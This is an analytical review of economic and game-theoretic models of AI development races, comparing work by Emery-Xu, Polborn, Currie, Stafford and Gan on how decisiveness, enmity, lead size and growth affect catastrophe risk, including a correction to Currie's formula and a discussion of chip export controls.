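Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that any nonzero risk rises with decisiveness when states know nothing or know only their own capability. With public information, they prove only that risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one that is close to a lottery. In their simulations, risk climbs steeply as decisiveness (m) increases, then declines slightly once m passes about 20.

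They also revise the claim that information is dangerous. Ignorance of one's own capability is still at least as safe as private knowledge of it. But the comparison between private and public information depends on m. In their main simulation, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. (The two are almost tied at the extreme, since the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5 per cent in both cases.)

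Lower decisiveness raises the risk by letting the weaker and less careful state win more often, but it also reduces the risk by making cutting corners less rewarding. The second effect is strongest when states can see that they are level, because a small cut in precaution matters most there under high decisiveness. A state that cannot see its rival's progress has to allow for the chance that the two are close, so it keeps taking risks. A commenter on the LessWrong essay concluded that somewhat more openness between teams is probably not a problem, since nobody can be sure who will win and a company that finishes second can still capture a lot of value.

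In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), players drop every restriction on AI use for a prize that is trivial compared with the disaster, if the contest is decisive enough. A player loses 1 in a disaster and gains π by winning, and the player with the highest AI use sets the danger for everyone. With two players, AI use stays below the maximum in equilibrium only if another 1 per cent of use would lower the survival probability by at least mπ/(4 + 2π) per cent, where m is the contest's decisiveness. (Polborn's m applies to the ratio of the players' efforts, so its values are not comparable with those above.) When the prize is a tenth of the loss from disaster, this threshold is 0.024 per cent at m = 1 and 0.48 per cent at m = 20. Polborn notes that the contest can also represent a division of the gains, in which a high m gives nearly everything to the strongest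 player.

The π in this condition is that of the player who values winning most. In any equilibrium without randomised choices, the others match that player, since falling behind would lose them the prize without reducing the danger. One hostile or greedy competitor can therefore cancel the effect of the others' goodwill. For the same reason, maximum AI use by everyone is always an equilibrium.

### Evidence from earlier races

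Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their results with historical cases, including the race to build the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of the path to a bomb. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 per cent of American GDP by 1944, and the project went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became less careful because it became more decisive. But the United States entered the war in December 1941, so enmity and decisiveness rose together, and either could explain the drop in care.

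Polborn uses the same episode to show how an individual might weigh victory against extinction. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which amounts to an enmity of zero. But he later agreed to continue if the risk was below about three in a million, so he did put some value on winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast two Cold War races in which the United States had different information about its rival. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of factories "turning out missiles like sausages" but did not back up the claim. The United States believed it was far behind and began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, was public proof of a small Soviet lead,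 and the United States put up its own satellite within four months. The model predicts urgency both from a state that privately thinks it is weak and from one that can see it is only just behind. But the missile case is mainly about how many weapons a state builds, and the space race carried little shared danger, so neither directly tests whether states drop precautions that protect everyone.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

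The loser of a race may already have run dangerous experiments, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the winner's precautions count for a fraction γ of overall safety and the loser's for the rest. A state's own precautions then count for γ if it wins and 1 − γ if its rival wins, but a safe outcome is worth only 1 − e times as much to the state when the rival wins. When states do not know their capabilities, their safety falls to 1 − e(1 − γ) times what it would be if only the winner's precautions counted.

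In the earlier example with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, equal responsibility (γ = 0.5) reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.375 and raises the risk from 50 to 62.5 per cent, because each state's care now partly benefits its rival's victory, which it would prefer not to happen. When states know their capabilities, the danger increases further because the loser is usually the weaker and less careful of the two. In the simulations, enmity does the most harm when the race is decisive and both sides contribute to the risk.

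### Ord's objection to the race to the bottom

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in an unpublished article, *AI races*, that companies are unlikely to reach an equilibrium with very little safety, because all parties have better options. His argument uses a simple model with few assumptions. The companies could choose at random which of them drops out of the race, or enforce an agreement on one part of their work, such as publishing safety research.

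When e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 and the teams have no information about capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium. It wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.375. If the teams instead tossed a coin and the winner developed AI alone with total safety, each could expect 0.75, twice as much.

But the team that loses the toss has a reason to break the agreement. It gets 0.5 if it stays out. If it secretly starts again with total safety, it has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.75, and it could do slightly better by taking slightly less precaution. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the teams can end up in a bad equilibrium even though a better bargain exists. Ord's objection is convincing to the extent that the teams can enforce their agreement. Armstrong and colleagues also write that coordination might let teams move away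 from the Nash equilibrium. A promise to publish safety research may be among the easier ones to enforce, since a rival can see whether a company has kept it.

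## Equilibrium AI use when AI makes everyone richer

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the value of winning does not depend on how recklessly the teams race, and the loser gains nothing from the winner's haste. Jones models a planner with no rivals, who gains from AI use because it brings growth. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) combines the race with growth from AI use. In its main model, the winner's AI use makes both sides richer but also increases the danger they share. The paper is a draft bachelor's thesis dated 9 February, apparently the latest version.

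Currie's most surprising result is that faster growth can make the rivals race less. An algebra mistake affects most of the draft's numbers, but this result still holds under many conditions after the correction.

### The rules

Two teams, which may be states or laboratories, choose their AI use at the same time. The leader has a head start of Δ. The team with the larger sum of head start and AI use wins, and ties go to the leader. If the leader uses *a* units of AI, the follower must use more than *a* + Δ to win.

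Growth and danger follow Jones's formulas and depend only on the winner's AI use. Everyone survives with probability e^(−σa). The winner consumes e^(ga), and the loser consumes a fraction 1 − b of that. (Currie calls b "enmity", but it measures only how much poorer the loser is.)

With log utility, the winner's utility is again v = ū + ga, the value of a year of life. The loser's utility is v + ln(1 − b). If b is 0.3, ln(1 − b) is −0.36, so defeat lowers the loser's utility by 0.36 however rich the winner becomes.

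### When the follower gives up

The follower can overtake or accept defeat. Its expected utility is

overtaking: e^(−σ(a + Δ)) × (v + gΔ)

accepting defeat: e^(−σa) × (v + ln(1 − b))

The follower is indifferent when these are equal. Dividing both by e^(−σa) gives

e^(−σΔ)(v + gΔ) = v + ln(1 − b)

which rearranges to

(1 − e^(−σΔ)) × (v + gΔ) = −ln(1 − b) + gΔ

The left-hand side is the expected loss from the extra danger of overtaking. The right-hand side is the gain, which consists of the winner's larger share and the growth from Δ more units of AI. As the leader uses more AI, v rises and the loss grows, while the gain stays the same. Beyond some level, the follower would rather lose. Solving for that level gives

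a = (K − ū)/g + Δ/(e^(σΔ) − 1)

where K = −ln(1 − b)/(1 − e^(−σΔ))

The leader uses just enough AI to keep the follower from overtaking it, or the planner's level if that is higher. Being overtaken would leave the leader with a smaller share and a greater danger, while using more AI than this would add danger that the extra growth does not justify.

When σΔ is small, the follower gives up at approximately

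v = g/σ + (−ln(1 − b))/(σΔ)

The planner stops when v reaches g/σ. The race adds the second term, which is the utility gained by taking the winner's share, divided by the danger of overtaking.

### The term missing from the draft

Currie's formula contains only the first part, a = (K − ū)/g. The proof gives a follower who overtakes the consumption from using a units of AI, although this follower would have used a + Δ. The proof therefore includes the danger of the extra units but omits the growth they produce, which makes overtaking look less attractive than it is under Currie's definition of the winner's payoff.

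The case b = 0 is a simple check. The loser then consumes as much as the winner, so neither side gains by winning, and the race should end close to the planner's choice. With Currie's baseline values, taken from Jones (g = 0.1, σ = 0.01 and ū = 6), and a lead of 1.8, the full formula gives 39.1 units. The follower would have to use 40.9 to overtake, so the two levels lie on either side of the planner's 40. Currie's formula gives −60. The mistake does not show in this case, because the leader in the draft chooses the higher of the formula's result and the planner's level, and so would still choose 40.

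The choice of formula matters more once the loser is poorer than the winner. Currie's formula implies that a leader with this head start could choose the planner's level and still deter the follower as long as b was below 16 per cent. The full formula lowers that limit to 0.16 per cent. Because the planner's choice is the best level of AI use, going slightly past it barely reduces expected utility. Moving from 40 units to 41.8 lowers a winner's expected utility from 6.703 to 6.702. If b is 30 per cent, a follower that accepts defeat at 40 units gets just 6.46, so it overtakes.

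### A worked example

Currie works through the case b = 0.3 and Δ = 1.8. K is then 0.357/0.0178, or 20. The first part of the formula gives (20 − 6)/0.1, or 140 units, and the missing part adds 99.

| | AI use | Survival | Consumption | Winner's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 40 | 67% | 55 times today's | 6.7 |
| Race, Currie's draft | 140 | 25% | 1.2 million times | 4.9 |
| Race, corrected | 239 | 9% | 24 billion times | 2.7 |

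Each side would get 6 if neither used AI. The race therefore leaves both much worse off than if nobody had developed the technology, even though the survivors are very rich.

At 239 units, a year of life is worth about 30 years' consumption. Overtaking would lower the chance of survival by a relative 1.8 per cent, an expected loss of 0.54. The follower would gain 0.36 from the winner's share and 0.18 from growth, which together equal the loss, so it would be indifferent. At the draft's 140 units, it would prefer to overtake, which would give it 4.89 instead of 4.85.

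The consumption figures are absurd as forecasts. They arise because log utility has no ceiling, so a follower keeps valuing a larger share long after it has become rich. The example is more useful for comparing different conditions than for predicting how much AI anyone will use.

### More than one equilibrium

The equilibrium is not unique when the teams choose at the same time, although Currie writes that it is "clearly unique". Suppose the leader uses 300 units and the follower 301.8, so that the leader wins on a tie. The follower gets 1.775 from losing and would get 1.769 from overtaking. Using less AI would gain it nothing, because the loser's AI use has no effect in this model. The leader gets 1.79, but if it used slightly less, it would lose the race and get 1.75. Neither team gains by changing its own choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with a 5 per cent chance of survival.

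The same argument works at every level above 239, provided the follower uses exactly Δ more than the leader. It also works when the planner's level would be enough to deter the follower. Two rivals could then use far more AI than the planner would choose, each because the other uses so much, even though the best outcome is achievable.

The higher equilibria are not very plausible, however. A follower that chooses 301.8 units would do at least as well with 240.8 whatever the leader did, and better whenever the leader used less than 300. If the leader used less than 239, the follower would still win, but with less danger. If the leader used between 239 and 300, the follower would lose, which is better for it than winning at 301.8.

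Letting the leader move first also selects the lowest equilibrium. The leader announces the lowest level of AI use that makes the follower give up, and the follower observes it before choosing its own. Currie uses this order of moves in a second, more elaborate model.

Having the leader move first also suits the simple model better. With simultaneous choices, the follower in the lowest equilibrium uses 240.8 units of AI and gains nothing from them. If those units cost it even a little, it would stop using AI. The leader would then drop to 40 units, and the follower would start again and overtake it, so no pair of fixed choices would be stable. A leader that moves first avoids this problem, but only if it can commit to using 239 units. Once the follower has stopped, the leader would rather use 40, and a follower that expects this has no reason to stop.

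Other models of AI races also have several equilibria. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that watch each other and can each stop permanently at any time. The model does not determine a single stopping point, so the paper proves upper and lower limits on how far the technology advances. In Currie's model, AI use has no upper limit when the teams choose simultaneously. The race figures below are for the lowest equilibrium.

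### How much poorer the loser is

The loser's shortfall has a very strong effect. With the other values unchanged, the results are:

| Loser's shortfall (b) | AI use in the race | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 164 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 239 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 428 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 1,330 | 2 in a million |

Even when the loser consumes 90 per cent as much as the winner, the gap is enough to more than double AI use, because overtaking a lead of 1.8 units adds so little danger. Around b = 0.3, each percentage-point reduction in the loser's shortfall lowers AI use by about 8 units.

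Currie bases the estimate of b on the Second World War, whose losers were punished relatively lightly. By 1980, Japan's GDP per head was about 77 per cent of America's, so Currie uses values of 0.2 to 0.3. This is weak evidence, because Japan was much poorer than the United States before the war and the 1980 gap therefore doesn't measure how much defeat reduced its income. A government deciding whether to race would also care about the first years after losing, not only about its country's position 35 years later. The guess matters because moving from one end of Currie's range to the other halves the chance of survival in the table.

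Races in which only the winner gets a prize are at the far end of the scale. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes "little upside for subsequent movers", which would put b close to 1. At b = 0.99, the leader in Currie's model would need about 2,600 units to deter the follower, and the number rises without limit as b approaches 1.

### Why faster growth can slow the race

In the example with b = 0.3, rivals use less AI in the race when AI brings more growth, even though winning would seem to be worth more. Doubling g from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers AI use from 239 units to 169, and the chance of survival doubles to 18 per cent.

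Currie explains this by a wealth effect. Growth makes both the winner and the loser richer, and richer people are less willing to risk their lives for a larger share. A person might take more risk to raise a daily income from $5 to $10 than from $50 to $100, even though the second gain is larger in dollars. In the model, the utility gained by taking the winner's share stays at 0.36, while the life that the follower puts at risk becomes more valuable. When AI brings faster growth, the rivals therefore deploy fewer units of it before the winner's share is no longer worth the danger.

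In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe a similar effect for a planner, whose willingness to pay for safety rises with wealth. Faster technological development can therefore lower risk in their model, partly because people sooner become rich enough to want more protection. Currie extends the idea to rivals and suggests that it might also help explain why there is less violence today than in earlier centuries.

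Growth also gives the follower a reason to overtake, because the extra units of AI would make it richer. Currie's formula leaves this out, so under that formula AI use in the race always falls when g rises. In the corrected formula, g appears only in (K − ū)/g, so the direction of the effect depends on whether K is larger than ū.

K is the value of life at which the follower would give up if the winner's share were its only reason to overtake. If K is above ū, people today would still compete for the share, and will do so until they become richer. With faster growth, they reach that point with less AI. If K is below ū, people already value their lives too much to compete for the share alone. Growth then keeps the race going, and faster growth leads to more AI use, as it does for the planner. With a lead of 1.8, the effect of growth on AI use reverses when the loser's shortfall is about 10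 per cent.

| Growth per unit (g) | Planner | Race, b = 0.05 | Race, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 37 | 379 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 68 | 239 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 83 | 169 |
| 0.4 | 85 | 91 | 134 |

All three columns approach about 100 units as growth becomes very fast. The winner's share then matters little compared with the gains both sides receive, so the rivals choose almost the same level as the planner. The race does the most damage when growth is slow. At g = 0.05, the planner would use no AI, but two rivals with b = 0.3 would use 379 units and have a 2 per cent chance of survival.

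Raising the utility of today's consumption, ū, by 1 lowers AI use by 1/g, or 10 units, both for the planner and in the race. If both rivals had a tenth of American consumption, ū would be 3.7 instead of 6. The planner would then use 63 units and the race would reach 262, so competition would add 199 units, the same as when ū is 6.

### How quickly the value of life rises

The strength of the wealth effect depends on how fast the value of life rises with income, and so on risk aversion (γ). The same indifference condition can be solved for higher values, again with b = 0.3 and a lead of 1.8:

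| Risk aversion (γ) | Planner's AI use | AI use in the race | Consumption after the race | Survival after the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 239 | 24 billion times today's | 9% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 16 | 4.9 times | 85% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 9 | 2.4 times | 92% |

A modest increase in risk aversion cuts the risk of disaster from near certainty to 15 per cent. The rivals still use more than three times as much AI as the planner would, but they soon become rich enough to stop. The wealth effect is also stronger. With γ = 2, doubling g raises the planner's AI use from 4.5 units to 5.5 but lowers that of the race from 16 to 9. In their own model, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner's tolerance of extinction risk responds much more to AI-driven growth when γ is 1 or less than when it is higher.

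Evidence on this comes from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The income elasticity of this value is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 1, the value of life rises in proportion to income, so a year of life stays worth the same number of years' consumption. The wealth effect requires an elasticity above 1. At today's American income, log utility implies an elasticity of about 1.17, and γ = 2 implies about 2.17.

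The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* analyses 276 studies from 49 countries. Most of its estimates of the elasticity are at or slightly above 1, and for the full dataset they range from 0.5 to 1.5. That fits log utility much better than γ = 2, and so favours the row of the table in which the race is most dangerous. But the data cannot reliably distinguish 1.17 from 1, and the two values give very different results in Currie's model. At exactly 1, a year of life would stay worth 6 years' consumption however rich people became. It would never reach the 10 years' consumption at which the planner stops, and the follower would not give up however much AI the leader used.

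The companion chapter, the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, advises governments to use an elasticity of 1 and suggests testing 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* similarly puts the elasticity at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. If the elasticity is below 1, the wealth effect reverses, and richer people would accept more danger for the same percentage gain. At 0.6, for example, doubling income would lower the value of a year of life from 6 years' consumption to about 4.5.

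Most of these estimates compare richer people or countries with poorer ones, whereas Currie's model concerns the same people becoming richer. The OECD's estimate from changes within countries over time is 1.6, but its confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 4.8, so it provides very little evidence. And no study can observe people thousands of times richer than today's Americans. The theoretical case for the wealth effect is therefore much stronger than the case for relying on it to slow a race.

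### When the prize is power

In Currie's model, the loser is poorer than the winner but otherwise lives in the same safe and prosperous world, whereas a real state may fear that losing would be worse than that. Currie finds it hard to imagine the United States persuading China not to race by promising enough GDP growth for everyone. Currie thinks the wealth effect should hold among rivals who trust each other not to "enslave or destroy" the loser.

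Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, raised a broader objection to an early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner model, which Aschenbrenner posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold 2019). A commenter there quotes Shulman as arguing that a world able to make such decisions collectively would have no nuclear arsenals, and that in the real world fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Currie's model avoids the first part of this objection by including rivals, but the second part still applies because those rivals compete only for consumption.

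The effect of such fears depends on whether the harm of domination grows as people become richer. Suppose first that defeat lowers utility by a fixed 3 units, half the value of a year of life today, on top of the 30 per cent loss of consumption. The 3 units add to the 0.36 in the follower's calculation, and the leader then needs about 1,920 units of AI to deter it, with a survival probability of around 5 in a billion. The wealth effect still exists, since doubling g would lower AI use to about 1,010, but it limits AI use only at levels where survival is already very unlikely.

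Now suppose that defeat takes away a fixed fraction e of the winner's utility, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. This might be the better description if freedom is worth more to people whose lives could otherwise be very good. The follower compares

overtaking: e^(−σΔ) × (v + gΔ)

accepting defeat: (1 − e) × v

With a lead of 1.8, the extra danger of overtaking lowers the chance of survival by 1.8 per cent of its value. If e is 1.8 per cent or more, the follower prefers to overtake at every level of v, because growth raises the value of life and the value of avoiding defeat in the same proportion, so the wealth effect disappears. The leader then cannot deter the follower with any amount of AI, and the race has no equilibrium with fixed choices.

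In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower can still be deterred because teams have a limited amount of safety to give up. If the leader's safety is 0.8, a follower that overtakes a lead of 0.2 gives up a quarter of it. If the leader's safety is 0.4, the follower gives up half. In Currie's model, 1.8 more units of AI always remove the same fraction of the remaining chance of survival, so only wealth can make the follower more cautious. Currie expects that in a real race, the main deterrent would be that each further unit of AI is more dangerous than the last, and that wealth would matter less.

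Several other models have no wealth effect because growth does not enter the prize in the same way. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so the loser never becomes richer through the winner's AI use. In the models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Catalini and colleagues, a rival's progress even makes an actor worse off.

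Currie's assumption seems most reasonable for companies in the same country. Their owners and employees would mostly share in the growth whichever company won, although the winner might become much richer. The assumption is harder to defend for hostile states. The United States and the Soviet Union both became much richer between 1950 and the mid-1980s while building tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

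## The size of the leader's advantage

In Currie's first model, a follower that wants to win has to use Δ more units of AI than the leader. A longer lead makes overtaking more dangerous, so the follower gives up sooner and the leader needs less AI to stay ahead. With a loser's shortfall of 30 per cent and the other baseline values unchanged, the corrected formula gives these results:

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's AI use | Survival | Winner's expected utility |
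|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 2% | 0.9 |
| 1.8 | 239 | 9% | 2.7 |
| 3.6 | 139 | 25% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 111 | 33% | 5.6 |
| 10 | 73 | 48% | 6.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 61% | 6.7 |
| 29.4 | 40 | 67% | 6.7 |

When the lead is small, the leader uses about 357/Δ more units of AI than the 40 the planner would choose, where Δ is the lead, so doubling the lead halves the excess. The first few units of lead therefore reduce AI use the most. Increasing the lead from 1.8 to 5 cuts AI use by 128 units, while increasing it from 10 to 20 cuts it by only 23. Each side would get a payoff of 6 if nobody used AI, and even the winner does worse than that unless its lead is at least 6.4.

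### Why the planner's level requires a lead of 29

Under the model's rules, the leader needs a lead eight times as large as the 3.6 given in Currie's draft to choose the planner's 40 units. The draft's figure is too low because it leaves out the growth that a follower gets from its extra AI use.

If a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, the growth from one more unit beyond the planner's 40 only just makes up for its danger. The first few extra units therefore leave a follower almost no worse off, while winning brings a gain of 0.36 however short the lead is. With a lead of 3.6, the extra danger lowers the follower's payoff by about 0.36, which in the draft cancels the gain from winning. But the extra growth makes up for nearly all of that, so the loss from the extra units needed to overtake is only about 0.006.

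The net cost rises with the square of the lead, at roughly 0.0005 × Δ². It reaches 0.36 at a lead of 27 by this approximation and 29.4 by the exact formula. That is a very long lead, enough AI to multiply consumption by 19, or 29 years of AI-driven growth if a unit stands for a year, as in Jones's model. The lead needed falls to about 15 if the loser's shortfall is 10 per cent and rises to 43 if it is 50 per cent.

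A shorter lead would also be enough if each unit of AI were more dangerous than the last, which Currie thinks is more realistic. Currie suggests a survival probability of e^(−σa²). If σ is set so that the planner still chooses 40 units, the leader needs a lead of about 15.

The draft's 3.6 would be correct for a slightly different race, in which the follower's extra units only make up lost ground and a follower who overtakes ends up only as rich as the leader would have been. The follower would then bear the danger of Δ more units without any growth beyond the leader's, as in the draft's formula. This could be the better assumption if the leader's head start consists of AI that has already made it richer. If the head start is only knowledge that the leader has not yet used, the longer lead is the relevant one.

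### A poorer follower

Currie also considers a follower that starts out poorer than the leader. Its people value their lives at fewer years of consumption, so the danger of overtaking deters them less. With a lead of 10 units, if the follower has a tenth of the leader's consumption, the leader's AI use rises from 73 units to 96 and the chance of survival falls from 48 to 38 per cent. The leader's wealth does not affect this result, because the leader has to use however much AI it takes to make the follower give up.

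The follower may be behind and poor for the same reason. Currie therefore defines the lead, Δ, as the amount of AI that would raise the follower's consumption to the leader's, and finds that this definition adds exactly Δ units to equilibrium AI use. The corrected formula gives the same increase. Under this definition, a lead of 1.8 gives 241 units instead of 239, and a lead of 10 gives 83 instead of 73.

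Currie concludes that a longer lead still makes the race safer except in extreme cases. Under the corrected formula, the exception arises in less extreme cases. AI use falls as the lead grows, to a minimum of 69 units at a lead of about 26, where the probability of survival is 50 per cent. The follower then consumes a thirteenth as much as the leader, and the gap between many countries today is at least as large. Beyond that point, a longer lead increases AI use, so the leader's use never falls to the planner's 40 units. The follower is by then so poor that it would like the leader to use more AI, even though the leader will win.

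### Deterring with computing power or with safety

In the first model, the leader can deter the follower only by using more AI. In Currie's second model, the leader has another option. Each team divides its output among consumption, safety research and computing power, and the first to accumulate enough computing power builds AGI. The leader chooses first, and the follower observes its choice. A follower that gives up devotes nothing to safety research or computing power and consumes all its output until AGI arrives.

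The follower pays 1.6 times as much for computing power, a figure Currie bases on the American advantage over China. If the leader spends 2 per cent of its output, which would bring AGI in about seven years, a follower with the same output has to spend more than 3.2 per cent to win. Without safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent. Safety research can remove up to nine-tenths of that risk, so the chance of survival is at most 91 per cent.

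The loser gets 70 per cent of the winner's utility after AGI, which is a much harsher defeat than getting 70 per cent of its consumption. The follower gives up if

0.7 × survival if the leader wins ≥ survival if the follower wins − cost of overtaking

where the cost is a fraction of the value of a safe future with AGI. More computing power for the leader raises the cost on the right. More safety research by the leader raises the left-hand side, because it makes losing less bad.

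Currie solves the model numerically. The less the leader spends on computing power, the more safety research it needs to keep the follower out. The leader ends up buying close to the least computing power that can still deter the follower, and makes up the difference with safety research. Both kinds of spending can be higher than the planner would choose, yet AGI arrives sooner and the risk is greater. Currie finds it plausible that China would demand extra American safety measures in exchange for not racing.

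At moderate levels of spending, however, computing power is a weak deterrent. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a follower that gives up 3.2 per cent of output for seven years loses about 0.03 per cent of the value of the future with AGI, while 30 per cent is at stake in the race. The leader then has to rely almost entirely on being safer. To deter a follower that could achieve a 60 per cent chance of survival, the leader has to offer 86 per cent. If the follower could achieve more than 64 per cent, no amount of safety research would be enough. Computing power becomes a strong deterrent only when the leader spends so much that a follower trying to keep up has little output left for safety or consumption.

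Safety research also deters a follower only if the follower can see it and believes it works. Data centres are easier to count, so a leader may be tempted to rely on computing power even where safety research would deter the follower more cheaply.

### When a capable laggard is the danger

In Currie's model, the leader always wins in equilibrium because it can deploy enough AI to make the follower give up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe that apparently never appeared in a journal, a state that is behind can deploy what it has and may still win.

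Two states each have a knowledge level from 1 to 3. In every period, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology, and has a fixed chance of moving up a level. More capable versions are more likely to win the race. A state that deploys the most capable version it can build takes the "full" risk of disaster, while one that deploys a version one level below its knowledge takes a smaller, "partial" risk. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works. A state's payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster.

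Suppose the full risk is 11 per cent and the partial risk is 1 per cent. Each attempt with level-1 technology has a 14 per cent chance of ending the race, whether by victory or disaster, and a state moves up a level in 1 per cent of periods. Two states tied at level 2 could both wait for level 3, and each would lose half the time. Deploying the level-1 version instead is worthwhile if

e × 14% > 2 × 1%

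so both states wait if enmity is below about 0.14, and the race carries no risk. Above that, they deploy the older version, and the race ends in disaster about 7 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that one state is still at level 1. It can only deploy the same capability at the full risk of 11 per cent, because it understands the technology less well. If enmity is 0.5, it prefers to wait, and the risk is again just under 7 per cent. If enmity is 0.9, the laggard deploys anyway, because waiting would almost certainly mean defeat. The race then ends in disaster about 41 per cent of the time. (These figures come from solving the model with values close to those in one of the draft's charts, where a one-step technology gap becomes more dangerous than a tie only if enmity and the performance of the older technology are both high.)

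A close race can be safer, because a laggard that caught up could compete just as well at a tenth of the risk per attempt. A laggard whose technology is too weak to give it a real chance is not dangerous either, because it gives up. The worst case is a hostile state that is behind but still able to win. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind also tended to take more risks.

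The disagreement with Currie comes mainly from what the leader can do about the laggard. When either state can deploy at any time, the leader cannot guarantee victory before level 3. The leader may even deploy earlier to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues obtain similar results when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, so the laggard's recklessness does not depend on the danger being shared.

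### How safer technology can increase the risk

The leader in Currie's model can deter the follower with safety research, but Stafford and colleagues show that safety research can also encourage deployment. If the most powerful version of a technology becomes safer, states may deploy it when they would otherwise have waited or used a weaker one. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster after fitting better brakes.

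In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the older version carries a risk of 5 per cent. When the newest version carries a risk above 20 per cent, neither state deploys anything while one is behind, and both deploy the older version if they draw level. When the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Solving the model with a risk of 21 per cent per deployment gives about a 4 per cent chance of disaster over the whole race. If researchers reduce the risk to 16 per cent, the chance of disaster rises to 17 per cent.

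Further safety improvements do reduce the danger, because the states are already deploying everything they have. But even if the newest version became as safe as the older one, the chance of disaster would be about 5 per cent, slightly higher than before the research began.

Risk compensation is a greater problem between states that are only mildly hostile. Bitter enemies may deploy their most powerful technology anyway, in which case making it safer simply helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until the results would reduce the risk substantially, or first make a less powerful version safer so that states could use it instead.

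The effect of the leader's safety research depends on who benefits from it. In Currie's second model, each team's safety spending protects only its own system, so the leader's research makes defeat more acceptable to the laggard without making it safer for the laggard to overtake. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, both states can use the improvement, so it also makes gambling less dangerous for the laggard. Publishing safety research would make a rival's victory safer, but it would make the leader's own victory no safer than keeping the results private. Whether the leader should publish therefore depends on how likely the rival is to deploy anyway.

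### Do chip export controls make the race safer?

Currie concludes that the United States should not sell chips to China, because sales would shrink the American lead. The corrected results for the first model also support a longer lead. If export controls lengthened the lead from 5 units to 10 and changed nothing else, AI use would fall from 111 to 73 and the chance of survival would rise from 33 to 48 per cent.

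But controls that lengthen the lead may well raise the stakes too. If they convinced China that losing would leave it 50 per cent poorer than the winner instead of 30 per cent, AI use would be 108 units, and nearly all the benefit of the longer lead would be gone.

The leader also has to use its advantage to slow down. Currie's leader does this automatically, because it knows the danger and wants to get as close as possible to 40 units. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader that races ahead to a certain distance, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of a longer lead from that of a longer pause. In Gan's simulations, the leader starts six months ahead, and the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race at full speed. If the leader pauses for 12 months, the longest it can stop without losing the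 lead, the chance falls to 29 per cent. The table shows what happens when policy also slows the follower.

| Change to the follower | Time to catch a halted leader | Catastrophe risk, 12-month pause | Catastrophe risk, longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
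| Spread of the leader's ideas halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

The first two changes, which represent restrictions on hardware, reduce the risk by only about one percentage point unless the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause. Protecting the leader's ideas helps more, because the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from them. Gan chose the numbers to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate them from data. The calculation also assumes that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's AI as well.

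American policy in late 2026 targeted both hardware and the spread of ideas. Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that Chinese companies had obtained up to a quarter of their computing power this way. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American efforts to limit distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one,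 work against the spread of ideas.

These measures could plausibly lengthen the American lead, but the Journal expects that American companies might get the chips that Chinese companies can no longer use. If American companies use those chips to go faster, the extra lead adds little safety in Gan's model, where most of the benefit of slowing the follower by limiting its hardware comes from a longer pause.

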